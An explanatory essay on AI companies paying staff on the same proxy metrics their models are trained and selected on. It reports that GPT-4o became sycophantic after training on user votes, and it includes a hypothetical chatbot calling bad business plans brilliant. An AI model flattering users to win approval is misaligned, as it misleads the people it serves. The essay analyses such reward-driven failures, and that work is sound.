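# When the people who train AI models are paid on the same metrics the models optimize

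## What does it mean for staff and models to be judged on the same number?

Companies that build AI models can seldom measure what they most want from them. Nobody can check whether a chatbot gave good advice across millions of conversations, or whether an hour on a video app was well spent. So companies count what they can see, such as clicks, approving votes, return visits and test scores. A measurable number that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure is called a proxy metric. Engineers train models to raise proxy metrics and use them to compare finished models. Employers also need a way to judge the engineers, and a number that everyone already tracks is a natural choice. A company that uses the same proxy metric for its models and its engineers has a shared metric.

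Suppose a team of forty at a company makes a chatbot. Users can rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team trains the model to earn more thumbs-up. About once a month, the team tests several candidate versions on small groups of users and releases the one whose users came back most often. Each January, the company pays everyone on the team a bonus that grows with daily active users, the number of people who use the chatbot on a given day. One October, an engineer notices that the model has begun telling people their bad business plans are brilliant. Fixing this will probably reduce thumbs-up votes. It may also reduce return visits, which would shrink the team's bonus. She may fix it anyway, but the arrangement gives her reasons to wait until after the bonus is paid.

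### Where a metric acts on the model

The most direct route is training. OpenAI described its own procedure in some detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning the model receives a prompt and writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training process adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. (In many such systems one signal comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval, so that people need not read every answer.)

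The weights on these signals matter as much as the signals do. Suppose the invented team scores each answer 70% on accuracy and 30% on user approval. A blunt answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, for a total of 0.78. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of 0.69, so training favors bluntness. If the team moves to equal weights, the blunt answer falls to 0.70 and the flattering one rises to 0.75. Training now favors flattery, although nobody has asked for it or changed their mind about accuracy.

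Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when a model update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests.

Metrics can also affect which version of a model a company releases after training. In an A/B test, the company gives two versions to random groups of users and compares a metric between them. OpenAI compares votes, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the April update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the best results on intelligence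 and safety evaluations. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI released it on April 25 and began rolling it back three days later.

Return visits could shape the model that people got without being part of the training signal. Anyone who looked only for an engagement target in the training code could miss their influence entirely. (Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent or messages sent.) Choosing among candidate models is cruder than training, since a company can only pick from the candidates it has, but repeating that choice with every release can move its models a long way in one direction.

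Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or comparisons for scoring and ranking models, affect models indirectly by changing what people decide to train next. OpenAI runs its own test sets in mathematics, coding and chat before a launch and treats the results "as a proxy for how useful our model is". Customers, investors and rivals also see published scores. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), this followed Google's release of Gemini 3, which had outperformed OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks.

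### How a metric reaches the staff

A bonus formula is the easiest channel to examine because it has to be written down. Reddit's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), prepared for its shareholders' annual vote, describes one. The executives' bonus for 2025 was based 40% on daily users, 40% on revenue and 20% on adjusted earnings. For the daily-user part, executives would receive half the target amount if the site averaged 119 million daily users, all of it at 124 million, and 225% at 136.5 million, with the payout rising in proportion between those points.

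These figures give the incentive strength, which is how much pay changes when the metric changes by one unit. Each extra million daily users added ten percentage points to the payout on that part of the bonus, and so four points to the whole bonus. Christopher Slowe, then Reddit's chief technology officer, had a target bonus of $310,500, so each extra million users was worth about $12,400 to him. Reddit ended the year at 121.4 million daily users, short of the target, but high revenue and earnings more than made up for the shortfall, and Slowe received $511,083.

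Most engineers encounter metrics in a less exact form, at their performance review. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) describes Meta's 2026 system, which sorts staff into four ratings, each with a multiplier for the base bonus. Meta expected about 20% of employees to earn the top rating, with a multiplier of 200%, and about 70% to earn the next one, at 115%. About 7% would get at most half their base bonus, and the last 3% would get nothing. A few exceptional performers could reach 300%. On a hypothetical base bonus of $20,000, moving from 115% to 200% would add $17,000.

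Angelo's account includes no product metric. A number such as retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month, would count in this system only if an engineer cited it as an achievement and the reviewers were impressed. The incentive can still be powerful, but nobody outside the review can calculate it. Promotion works in much the same way, except that it brings a lasting raise.

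Company shares tie staff pay to the metrics that investors care about. In March 2026 Meta offered senior leaders stock options for the first time since it went public in 2012, and Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026) reported a first milestone of $1,116.08 a share. Chen and Yu, in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*, list the chief technology and product officers among the people covered. If investors care about daily users, these executives have a reason to care too. But share prices depend on much else, and an engineer with ordinary stock can hardly expect one ranking change to move the price.

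The last channel of reward is access to computing power and colleagues, without which an AI researcher can do very little. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company told reporters that those who did not work on language models were often refused or given too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's computing power and investment. Even on the critics' account, executives were favoring a line of research and a product, and the reporting does not show that they allocated computing power according to a metric. A team whose metric is rising presumably gets computing power more easily, though.

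### What goes wrong with a proxy

Return visits are a typical proxy metric. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Often it does. People also return to things that do them no good, and when OpenAI studied its users' well-being with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the heaviest users. (Heavy use may have been a symptom of their troubles. The finding still makes it hard to read every return visit as a success.)

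Gaming means raising a metric in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. In 2026, for example, an internal Amazon ranking scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, and Amazon had to pay for the computing (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). The ranking was apparently enough to motivate them, even without a bonus formula tied to it. Amazon shut the ranking down and said it had never been a formal or approved tool.

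Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines aim at it. Gaming is one cause, but this can also happen without any intent to deceive. OpenAI had good reason to think users' votes were informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Once votes had more influence on training, the model produced more of whatever attracts favorable votes, including flattery, and a thumbs-up became weaker evidence of a good answer.

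Amazon's engineering leaders seem to hope that they can avoid Goodhart's law by being careful. In an October 2026 memo to software engineers, they called measures such as AI tool adoption and token usage (the quantity of text an AI model processes) "deeply flawed", but kept them because they had so far correlated well with the results that matter. That is a fair reason to look at the measures, but it gives little reason to expect the correlation to survive once engineers believe that their careers depend on them.

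### One number, or two that move together

The invented chatbot team trains models on votes, selects them on return visits and pays staff on daily users, so strictly speaking it has no shared metric. Return visits add directly to daily users, because everyone who uses the chatbot on a given day is either new or returning. Votes have no such arithmetical link to daily users, and the two rise together only as long as the answers people vote for also bring them back.

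Votes and daily user numbers can easily diverge. A price cut or an advertising campaign brings in users without improving the model's answers. Flattery might win votes for a week but bore people within two months, in which case daily users fall while votes stay high among those who remain. OpenAI came close to describing this problem in its first account of the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), where it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

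Suppose the engineer who spotted the flattery in October has a bonus that depends on votes. Every correction that loses votes then reduces her pay. If her bonus instead depends on daily users over a whole year, and flattery eventually drives people away, she has a financial reason to correct the training signal. This works only if votes and daily users diverge soon enough for her to see it. In OpenAI's tests of HH, users preferred the answers and came back more often, so a bonus based on daily users would have favored HH too. This leaves open whether pay adds to the pressure on a model or only repeats it.

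Reddit shows how hard it can be to establish that staff and models are judged on the same metric. Its proxy statement describes an executive bonus formula that counts anyone who opens the site or app at least once in 24 hours. The statement also says that Reddit's use of AI and machine learning to make the feed more relevant affects how often new users return. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Reddit (2026) called growing its daily active user base its top priority. Executives' pay and the feed's purpose are therefore closely aligned. But neither document shows that engineers train the feed's ranking model on daily users, or choose between versions of it by that number. The model may instead predict clicks or votes, in which case the two metrics would be correlated but not the same.

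### Three grades of evidence

People often say that a company "rewards" engagement, and they can mean very different things by it. The evidence comes in three grades:

1. A documented pay formula, where a source names the metric as an input to pay.
2. A promotion or review criterion, where a source shows that reviewers consider the metric but gives no rule for turning it into money.
3. A team goal with no shown link to pay.

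Reddit's bonus plan is a documented pay formula, but the published table covers only five executives and doesn't show how its engineers are paid. Facebook once had a formula that covered far more of its staff. Lev-Ram (2019) reported in *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress* that user growth and increased sharing had been among six factors in the employee bonus, at a company of nearly 36,000 people. Those factors measured company-wide performance, which Business Insider listed as one of four inputs to a bonus, along with an employee's earnings, bonus target and individual performance. In 2019, Facebook replaced the factors with broader social goals that had no fixed weights, so the board's compensation committee now had to decide how much they affected pay.

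Review criteria are even vaguer. Janelle Gale, Meta's head of personnel, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 reviews, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese report on employers who count tokens. This criterion concerns how staff use AI, and it becomes a shared metric only if someone also trains or selects a model by the same number. Windows Central, covering the 2025 pay of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reproduced a list of achievements that included more than 100 million monthly users for the company's Copilot apps. The figure's inclusion suggests that it affected his pay, but how much is unknown.

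Team goals are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to read too much into. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent all employees a message linking to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that in meeting after meeting at xAI, Elon Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend conversing with the chatbot Grok. Neither report connects the number to anybody's bonus or promotion. Managers probably give such goals at least some weight when they write reviews, but that is an inference, and a bonus plan would be much better evidence.

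Some cases don't fit a single grade. Amazon's leaders told engineers in a memo that it was appropriate to use the flawed metrics, with care and judgment, when thinking about their careers. Tilo points out that the memo leaves open whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotion decisions. An engineer could reasonably assume that they do.

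## What does economics predict when pay follows an imperfect measure?

Until the 1990s, the standard economic model of pay could not account for an engineer who wins votes by making a chatbot flatter people. In that model, an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, so it ties pay to the worker's output. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, points out that the model defines "output" as everything the employer cares about apart from wages, so a worker who raises it has, by definition, done something useful.

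The management scholar Steven Kerr had described this problem in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Kerr collected cases of politicians, soldiers, doctors, professors and others whose rewards encouraged something different from what people wanted of them. He mainly blamed a fascination with simple numerical standards and too much emphasis on the parts of a job that are easy to see. Gibbons adds later examples. Division managers at H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, both of which cost the company money.

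Kerr's argument assumes little more than that people do what earns rewards. It is not a mathematical proof, and because his examples are all failures, they cannot show how often such rewards fail. An employer also cannot use it to work out how large a bonus on a flawed measure should be. For that, economists needed a model in which the measure could differ from the goal.

### How large should the bonus be?

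Gibbons sets out a simple model of this kind, and the invented chatbot engineer can serve as its worker. Suppose her bonus depends on thumbs-up votes. She can put effort *a* into making answers better, and effort *g* into making them more flattering. Votes respond to both, so the metric is

m = a + kg

where k is how far a unit of gaming moves the metric, compared with a unit of useful effort. The true value of her work is

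V = a − hg

where h is the harm that each unit of gaming does. Effort becomes more tiring the more of it she has already put in, so its cost to her is (a² + g²)/2. The company pays her s + bm: a salary s, plus b for each unit of the metric. This b is the incentive strength.

She chooses a and g to maximize her pay minus the cost of her effort. One more unit of useful effort earns her b and costs her a, so she stops when a = b. One more unit of gaming earns her bk and costs her g, so she stops when g = bk. The ratio of gaming to useful work is therefore always k, so a smaller bonus reduces both without improving the mix.

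The company has to offer enough in total to keep her, so it ends up paying for all her effort, including the part that goes into flattery. Its best choice of b makes true value minus the cost of effort as large as possible. With her choices filled in, that difference is

b(1 − hk) − b²(1 + k²)/2

which is largest when

b* = (1 − hk)/(1 + k²)

| Effect of gaming on the metric (k) | Harm from gaming (h) | Best incentive strength (b*) | Useful effort | Gaming | Metric | True value |
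|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When gaming is harmless, the metric equals 1 whether k is 0, 1 or 2. A director who saw only the votes would think three teams with these values of k were equally good, although one produces a fifth of the value of another.

Now suppose that k is 2, gaming is harmless, and the company ignores the problem and sets b at 1. The engineer puts in one unit of useful effort and two of gaming. Votes shoot up to 5, true value is 1, and her effort costs 2.5, so she and the company together are 1.5 worse off than if she had done nothing. If each unit of gaming also does half a unit of harm, the damage cancels her useful work exactly. True value then stays at zero however large the bonus is, while votes keep climbing. That is why the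 best bonus in the last row is zero. (If hk is greater than 1 the formula gives a negative bonus, but an employer would hardly pay an engineer to lose votes, since she could do that without any effort.)

The optimal bonus in the model is the one that is best for the employer and the worker together, so a company that does not suffer from the harm has no reason to include it. If k = 2 and h = 1/2 again, but all the harm falls on users, the company behaves as if h were zero and sets b at 1/5. The engineer then does 1/5 of a unit of good and 1/5 of a unit of harm, but only the good affects the company. The theory therefore gives no assurance that a well-run business will weaken its bonuses enough to protect its users.

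Nobody has measured k or h for a real chatbot team, and k could change. For instance, it would rise if a more capable model could win votes in new ways with little effort from the engineer.

### Why a correlated metric can still be a bad one

Much of this reasoning goes back to George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), which assumes that before acting, a worker learns something about the situation that the employer does not know. For example, an engineer may notice that flattery is winning votes easily this month. If votes determine her pay, she works hardest where votes respond most, which may not be where her work does the most good. Baker showed that the employer should therefore weaken the incentive. This holds even if the worker does not dislike risk, provided the employer cannot pay directly for true value.

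Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), which Gibbons discusses from an earlier draft, argues that a good performance measure rewards the actions that serve the goal. A measure can correlate closely with the goal and still fail to do this. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and its company's share price. The two may move together because booms and recessions affect both, but a manager paid on earnings still has reason to neglect the long run.

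In the worked example, effort affects true value in the proportions (1, −h) and the metric in the proportions (1, k). Each pair can be drawn as an arrow, and the best bonus depends on the arrows' relative lengths and the angle between them. The more closely the arrows align, the larger the bonus should be. With k = 2 and h = 1/2, the arrows are at right angles, so the bonus should be zero.

Amazon's leaders defended their measures of AI use by citing a past correlation. That correlation could come from good engineers who happened to use AI a lot, or from projects that were going well anyway. Baker's test would be whether rewarding the measure leads engineers to do more useful work.

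### Noise, risk and bonuses with steps

Votes also change for reasons that no engineer controls, such as an outage or a rival's launch. Most people want extra pay for taking on an uncertain income, so a bonus on a noisy metric costs the employer more than the same bonus on a stable one. In the older model that Gibbons reviews, the cost of this risk is rb²σ²/2, where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. Adding that cost to the worked example gives

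b* = (1 − hk)/(1 + k² + rσ²)

With k = 1, h = 0 and rσ² = 2, the best incentive strength falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Noise and gaming are separate reasons for a weaker bonus, and a metric can easily have both problems.

The evidence for the noise term is rather poor. Economists usually test it by checking whether employers use less incentive pay in more uncertain settings. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) found that research had not supported this prediction well. The case against paying for a metric that staff can game still holds, because the first version of b* assumed no dislike of risk.

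Another simplification is that every extra unit of the metric earns the same amount. Real bonuses often have steps, and Gibbons explains that a worker who has passed a threshold has no further reason to try. A worker just short of it has a very strong reason. Meta's performance ratings create steps of this kind, so two engineers with the same contract could have quite different incentives near the end of a review period.

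### How paying for one task can starve another

In the worked example, a larger bonus always produces more useful effort, even if it also produces flattery, because the example assumes that an hour of gaming does not make an hour of useful work any harder. Gibbons notes that this assumption rules out tasks that compete for a worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study that kind of competition in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

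Holmstrom and Milgrom open with a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The critics argued that a fixed wage would be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which they can be right.

Suppose an employer can measure one task perfectly and cannot measure another at all. Their solution for the best bonus on the measured task then reduces to

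b* = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's effort costs, is the amount of unmeasured work she gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose the chatbot engineer can either tune the model for votes, worth 1 per unit, or check its answers for false claims, which is worth 3 per unit but isn't measured. If each unit of tuning displaces a third of a unit of checking, the best bonus on votes is 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0, even though votes contain no noise and tuning does no harm.

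The fraction can also be negative. If the engineer reads hundreds of conversations to tune the model, she may find it easier to spot false claims, and then the company should pay more for votes than it otherwise would. So the theory isn't a general argument against performance pay.

The paper's starkest result concerns a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, courteous and helpful. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing without this unmeasured care. They also assume that the builder will work a certain number of hours without any bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. Under these assumptions a fixed wage is best, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

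With a fixed wage, the builder divides the hours as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends no time on care and the job loses all its value. A penalty for speed is no better, because the builder does nothing to finish on time and works fewer hours overall.

The "however small" claim is the least believable part, because it assumes a worker who has no preference between the tasks, and plenty of engineers would give up some money to avoid releasing a model that misleads people. It is easier to accept the broader prediction that the harder it is to measure one important part of a job, the less an employer should pay for the other parts. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this prediction to explain why so many employees receive little or no incentive pay. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants,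 kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, so strong short-term rewards are safer for franchisees than for employees.

Putting a bigger bonus on the neglected task can backfire, because a stronger reward on a poor measure attracts more gaming. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes this argument about managers who divide resources between a well-measured and a poorly measured aim. Its remedy is to choose managers who already care about the poorly measured aim. For an AI company, this would make hiring part of the incentive system, since the same bonus would tempt some engineers much more than others.

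### A benchmark as a contract with a laboratory

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI benchmarks. The employer is a benchmark designer, who decides how much each test item counts toward the total score, and the worker is an AI laboratory, which spends money on training to raise that score. Most benchmarks average their items, but Haupt and colleagues look for the weights that would lead the laboratory to make the most valuable improvements, after allowing for their cost.

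The laboratory chooses among activities such as pretraining (the first, broad stage of training on text), supervised finetuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. Each activity may raise several items at once, and each has a rising cost. Luck also matters, because two training runs with the same recipe can produce different scores. The laboratory dislikes this risk and takes it into account when it decides how much to spend. The designer's best weights are

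v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

The list w gives the social value of improving each item. M measures how strongly the laboratory's efforts respond to the weight on each item, including spillovers between items. Σ is the noise in the scores, and r measures how much the laboratory dislikes risk. In words, the designer starts with each item's value, adjusts for how easily training can improve it, and then reduces the weight on items with noisy scores.

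With a single item the formula becomes

v* = xw/(x + rs)

where x is how easily the item improves and s is its noise. If w = 1, x = 4 and rs = 1, the weight is 0.8. If rs rises to 4, the weight falls to 0.5. This is the older formula for a worker's bonus in different symbols, with a laboratory in place of the worker.

With several items, the formula can give a worthless item more weight than a useful one. Suppose one kind of training raises two items equally. Only one of them is worth anything, but its score has a variance of 4, while the other's has a variance of 1. If r, the value of the useful item and the costs are all set to 1, the useful item gets a weight of 1/9 and the worthless one gets 4/9. The worthless item is a good proxy because its score varies less, but it stops being one as soon as the laboratory finds some training that raises it alone.

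This model mostly leaves out gaming in the earlier sense. Haupt and colleagues calculate social value from the item scores, so a laboratory that trained on leaked answers would appear to have made a real improvement. The model also leaves out anything that no item tests, including most of what worried critics of test-based pay for teachers. The formula is best read as advice on weighting items that already measure something real.

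The researchers compared existing items in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and several sets of mathematics questions. They estimated an item's value from a survey of 1,500 workers, who said which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. They used a language model to link test items to kinds of work, and checked a sample of its choices against those of two people. They estimated ease of improvement from versions of a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had received different amounts of training, and noise from repeated training runs of a model with 410 million parameters.

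Few items matched what workers wanted. Among tasks that AI might automate, only 6% of the links between items and work fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper, while 27% to 29% fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI. Mathematics items did particularly badly. Each of the 52 in a sample of 317 scored worse than at least one general-knowledge item on the two value scores taken together. This second finding depends heavily on the survey asking only workers and leaving out students, consumers and scientists who use AI.

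Supervised finetuning was the cheapest way to improve about half the items, reinforcement learning about a third, and pretraining 14%. Items in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the finetuning group. A plain average would therefore give a laboratory reason to focus on what finetuning can fix. Scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge were noisier than those on the other benchmarks, and HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU even after adjustment for difficulty.

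The models in these tests were several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones, so the costs and noise levels may not carry over. Haupt and colleagues also do not calculate a final set of weights, which would require choosing a value for r and a single definition of social value.

An appendix considers two laboratories competing for a prize, which is closer to how leaderboards work. The formula has the same form, but r is replaced by a quantity that depends partly on the size of the prize and can be negative. If the prize for first place is large enough, the best benchmark gives extra weight to noisy items, because noise weakens the incentive to compete when the laboratories are competing too hard. This recommendation is odd, but it fits the worked example, where an employer that could not reduce b would also want a metric that responded less to effort.

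In every version of this model, the agent is the laboratory, not an individual employee, and the model contains no salaries, bonuses or promotions. A laboratory under heavy pressure to top a leaderboard could pass that pressure on by rewarding researchers for every point they gain. It could also pay them a flat salary, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument supports if much of their work is hard to measure.

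## What happened when other workers were paid on a measure?

Some employers have paid for a measured result and got much more of what they wanted. Between 1994 and 1995, Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windshields, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, which paid them for each job. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44%. Profits rose too, so hourly wages had apparently been less profitable for the company.

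The data covered about 3,000 workers, according to ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*. They came from a single company before and after it switched to piece rates, with no control group. The 44% increase came both from installers working faster and from piece rates attracting more capable installers. In a 1996 working paper, Lazear estimated the gain at 20% to 36%, depending on what he held constant. About half of the gain he could trace to individual workers went to them as higher wages.

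An installer on piece rates could also earn more by rushing and leaving leaks. According to Living Economics, a teaching site, this didn't pay at Safelite because a computer system linked every windshield to its installer, who had to fix faulty work at their own expense.

A teacher's work is much harder to measure. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomized trial of teacher bonuses in rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial covered 500 schools and about 55,000 students (Marginal Revolution, *Teacher Performance Pay*, 2009). Some schools paid bonuses to individual teachers and some to the staff as a group. Others got a cash grant or an extra teacher with no conditions attached, and a control group got nothing.

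An earlier paper on the trial, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, reports that the bonus depended on how much a teacher's students improved on average, in tests that outsiders administered, and that it averaged only 3% of annual pay. Students in the bonus schools scored 0.19 standard deviations higher in mathematics than students in the control schools, and 0.12 higher in language. The mathematics gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

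Muralidharan and Sundararaman also looked for signs that teachers were only coaching for the test. Coaching should help most with "mechanical" questions, but scores also rose on "conceptual" ones and in subjects that earned no bonus. Teachers might also have pushed out weak students, but PDEL, a research lab at the University of California, San Diego, reports that students were no more likely to leave the bonus schools. Per rupee spent, the bonuses raised scores three times as much as the grants and extra teachers did. These results look like the favorable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, where work on the measured task makes the unmeasured work easier. But they stop at two years, and teachers might need longer to learn how to game a test.

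### Altered tests, late reports and cheap software

Some teachers in Chicago changed their students' answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year. They looked for third- to seventh-grade classes with both an unexpected swing in scores, such as a big jump that vanished the next year, and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same run of correct responses on many students' sheets. The true rate could be higher, because careful cheating leaves fewer traces.

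A statistical method for detecting cheating can wrongly flag good teachers whose classes made large, real gains. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) therefore checked such a method against a closely monitored retest of more than 100 Chicago classrooms in spring 2002. Scores dropped sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged for likely cheating.

Cheating by teachers responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives, and Jacob and Levitt warn especially about "bright line" rules, where a small difference in score has a large consequence. The stakes were rising across the country at the time. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions merit pay of up to $25,000 in California and states where the whole staff of a failing school had to reapply for their jobs.

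Workers can also game a measure without falsifying anything. A federal program in the United States gave awards to local job-training agencies for results such as trainees finding work, and the agencies had some choice over when to report each result. Courty and Marschke found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that agencies timed their reports to collect the largest awards. They also found that this practice affected the training and set back the program's real goal. The awards went to agencies, not individual employees, so an organization can evidently pass on this kind of pressure without a personal bonus formula.

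Gaming is usually hidden, but Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, suggest a way to detect it from outside. The researcher compares the correlation between the measure and the real goal before and after people are rewarded on the measure. If the correlation falls, people have probably found ways to raise the measure without serving the goal. Their data from a public organization fit this pattern. A chatbot company could run the same test by comparing users' votes with expert ratings of the same answers, before and after it starts training on the votes.

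Software salespeople also manipulate the timing of deals to earn more commission. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading seller of business software whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more in a quarter. If the rate were 5% on the first $1 million in a quarter and 15% after that, two $1 million deals would earn $100,000 in commission in separate quarters but $200,000 in the same quarter. The salesperson could offer the second customer 10% off to sign early and still earn $185,000. The company would lose $100,000 in revenue and pay $85,000 more in commission.

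Larkin compared prices across quarters and found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would pay them more. The mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. Larkin also checked whether the company itself was charging some customers less on purpose. The salespeople were still selling software to real customers, so a director who looked only at the number of deals would have seen nothing wrong.

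### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo were supposed to sell customers more products, such as checking accounts and credit cards. According to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors issued after a scandal, a branch banker in early 2012 could receive a bonus of $250 for the quarter by making about nine qualifying sales a day. The bonus was $500 for about eleven sales a day and $800 for thirteen. Managers also ranked staff by sales, and after 2010 sales counted toward performance ratings as well as bonuses. Senior staff called some of the sales goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

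Thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened accounts or ordered cards that customers had not asked for. The bank's own analysis, covering May 2011 to July 2015, found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorized, though some may have been legitimate, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016). The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for improper sales practices. The bureau fined the bank $100 million, and the bank accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

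To check the quality of new accounts, the bank tracked the share into which customers put more than a trivial sum. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if that share fell below 85%. Bankers gamed this measure too, by moving money from a customer's existing account into the new one. The head of the Arizona region treated the standard as a limit on how many bad accounts her staff could open. She told a district manager to stay above 87.5% and warned of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

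Across the bank, the funded share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. During the recovery, the bank slowed the growth of its sales goals and put more resources into the problem, so it is hard to tell which helped more. Bankers often held back December accounts to count them in the new year, during a January sales drive, much like Larkin's salespeople.

Pay was only part of the problem. Employees who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses, and many feared losing their jobs if they missed a goal. An employee who went from nine sales a day to thirteen earned an extra $550 a quarter, a small sum compared with the loss of a job. The managers who could have corrected the goals also had bonuses tied to sales, which made up a third of the bonus requirements for district managers and generally 20% to 25% for more senior regional managers.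 The bank's retail leaders knew about the low-quality accounts and tolerated them as a by-product of selling. Some regional leaders objected, and the directors' investigation credited them for it, but the bank kept the goals until 2016.

### A quota for using AI

The most detailed evidence comes from a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 it gave its non-production staff an AI assistant that could search technical documents and customer records. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but only 14.8% of staff tried it in the first month. The company then ordered about 5,000 employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. It gave employees a formal warning the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

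Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) obtained the text and time of every query for *When Less Is More*. The quota seems to have got people to try the assistant. By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used it at least once, but the quota applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group. Few users went far past the quota of 200 queries. In 12% of the monthly records with any use, the employee had sent exactly 200, and only 5% of the records went above 220. Use also rose before the deadline, from about 3% of the month's queries on an ordinary workday early in the month to 7% to 8% on each of the last few workdays.

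Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it was personal or off-task, or if it exactly repeated one the same employee had already sent that month. They had a language model judge relevance from the query and the employee's job, and its labels agreed closely with those of three human readers on 1,000 queries. By this count, 31% of queries under the 200-query quota were repeated or off-task. The real waste may have been greater, because the count misses reworded duplicates and sensible-looking questions whose answers nobody read. Some repeats may have been honest second attempts, but they clustered near the deadline.

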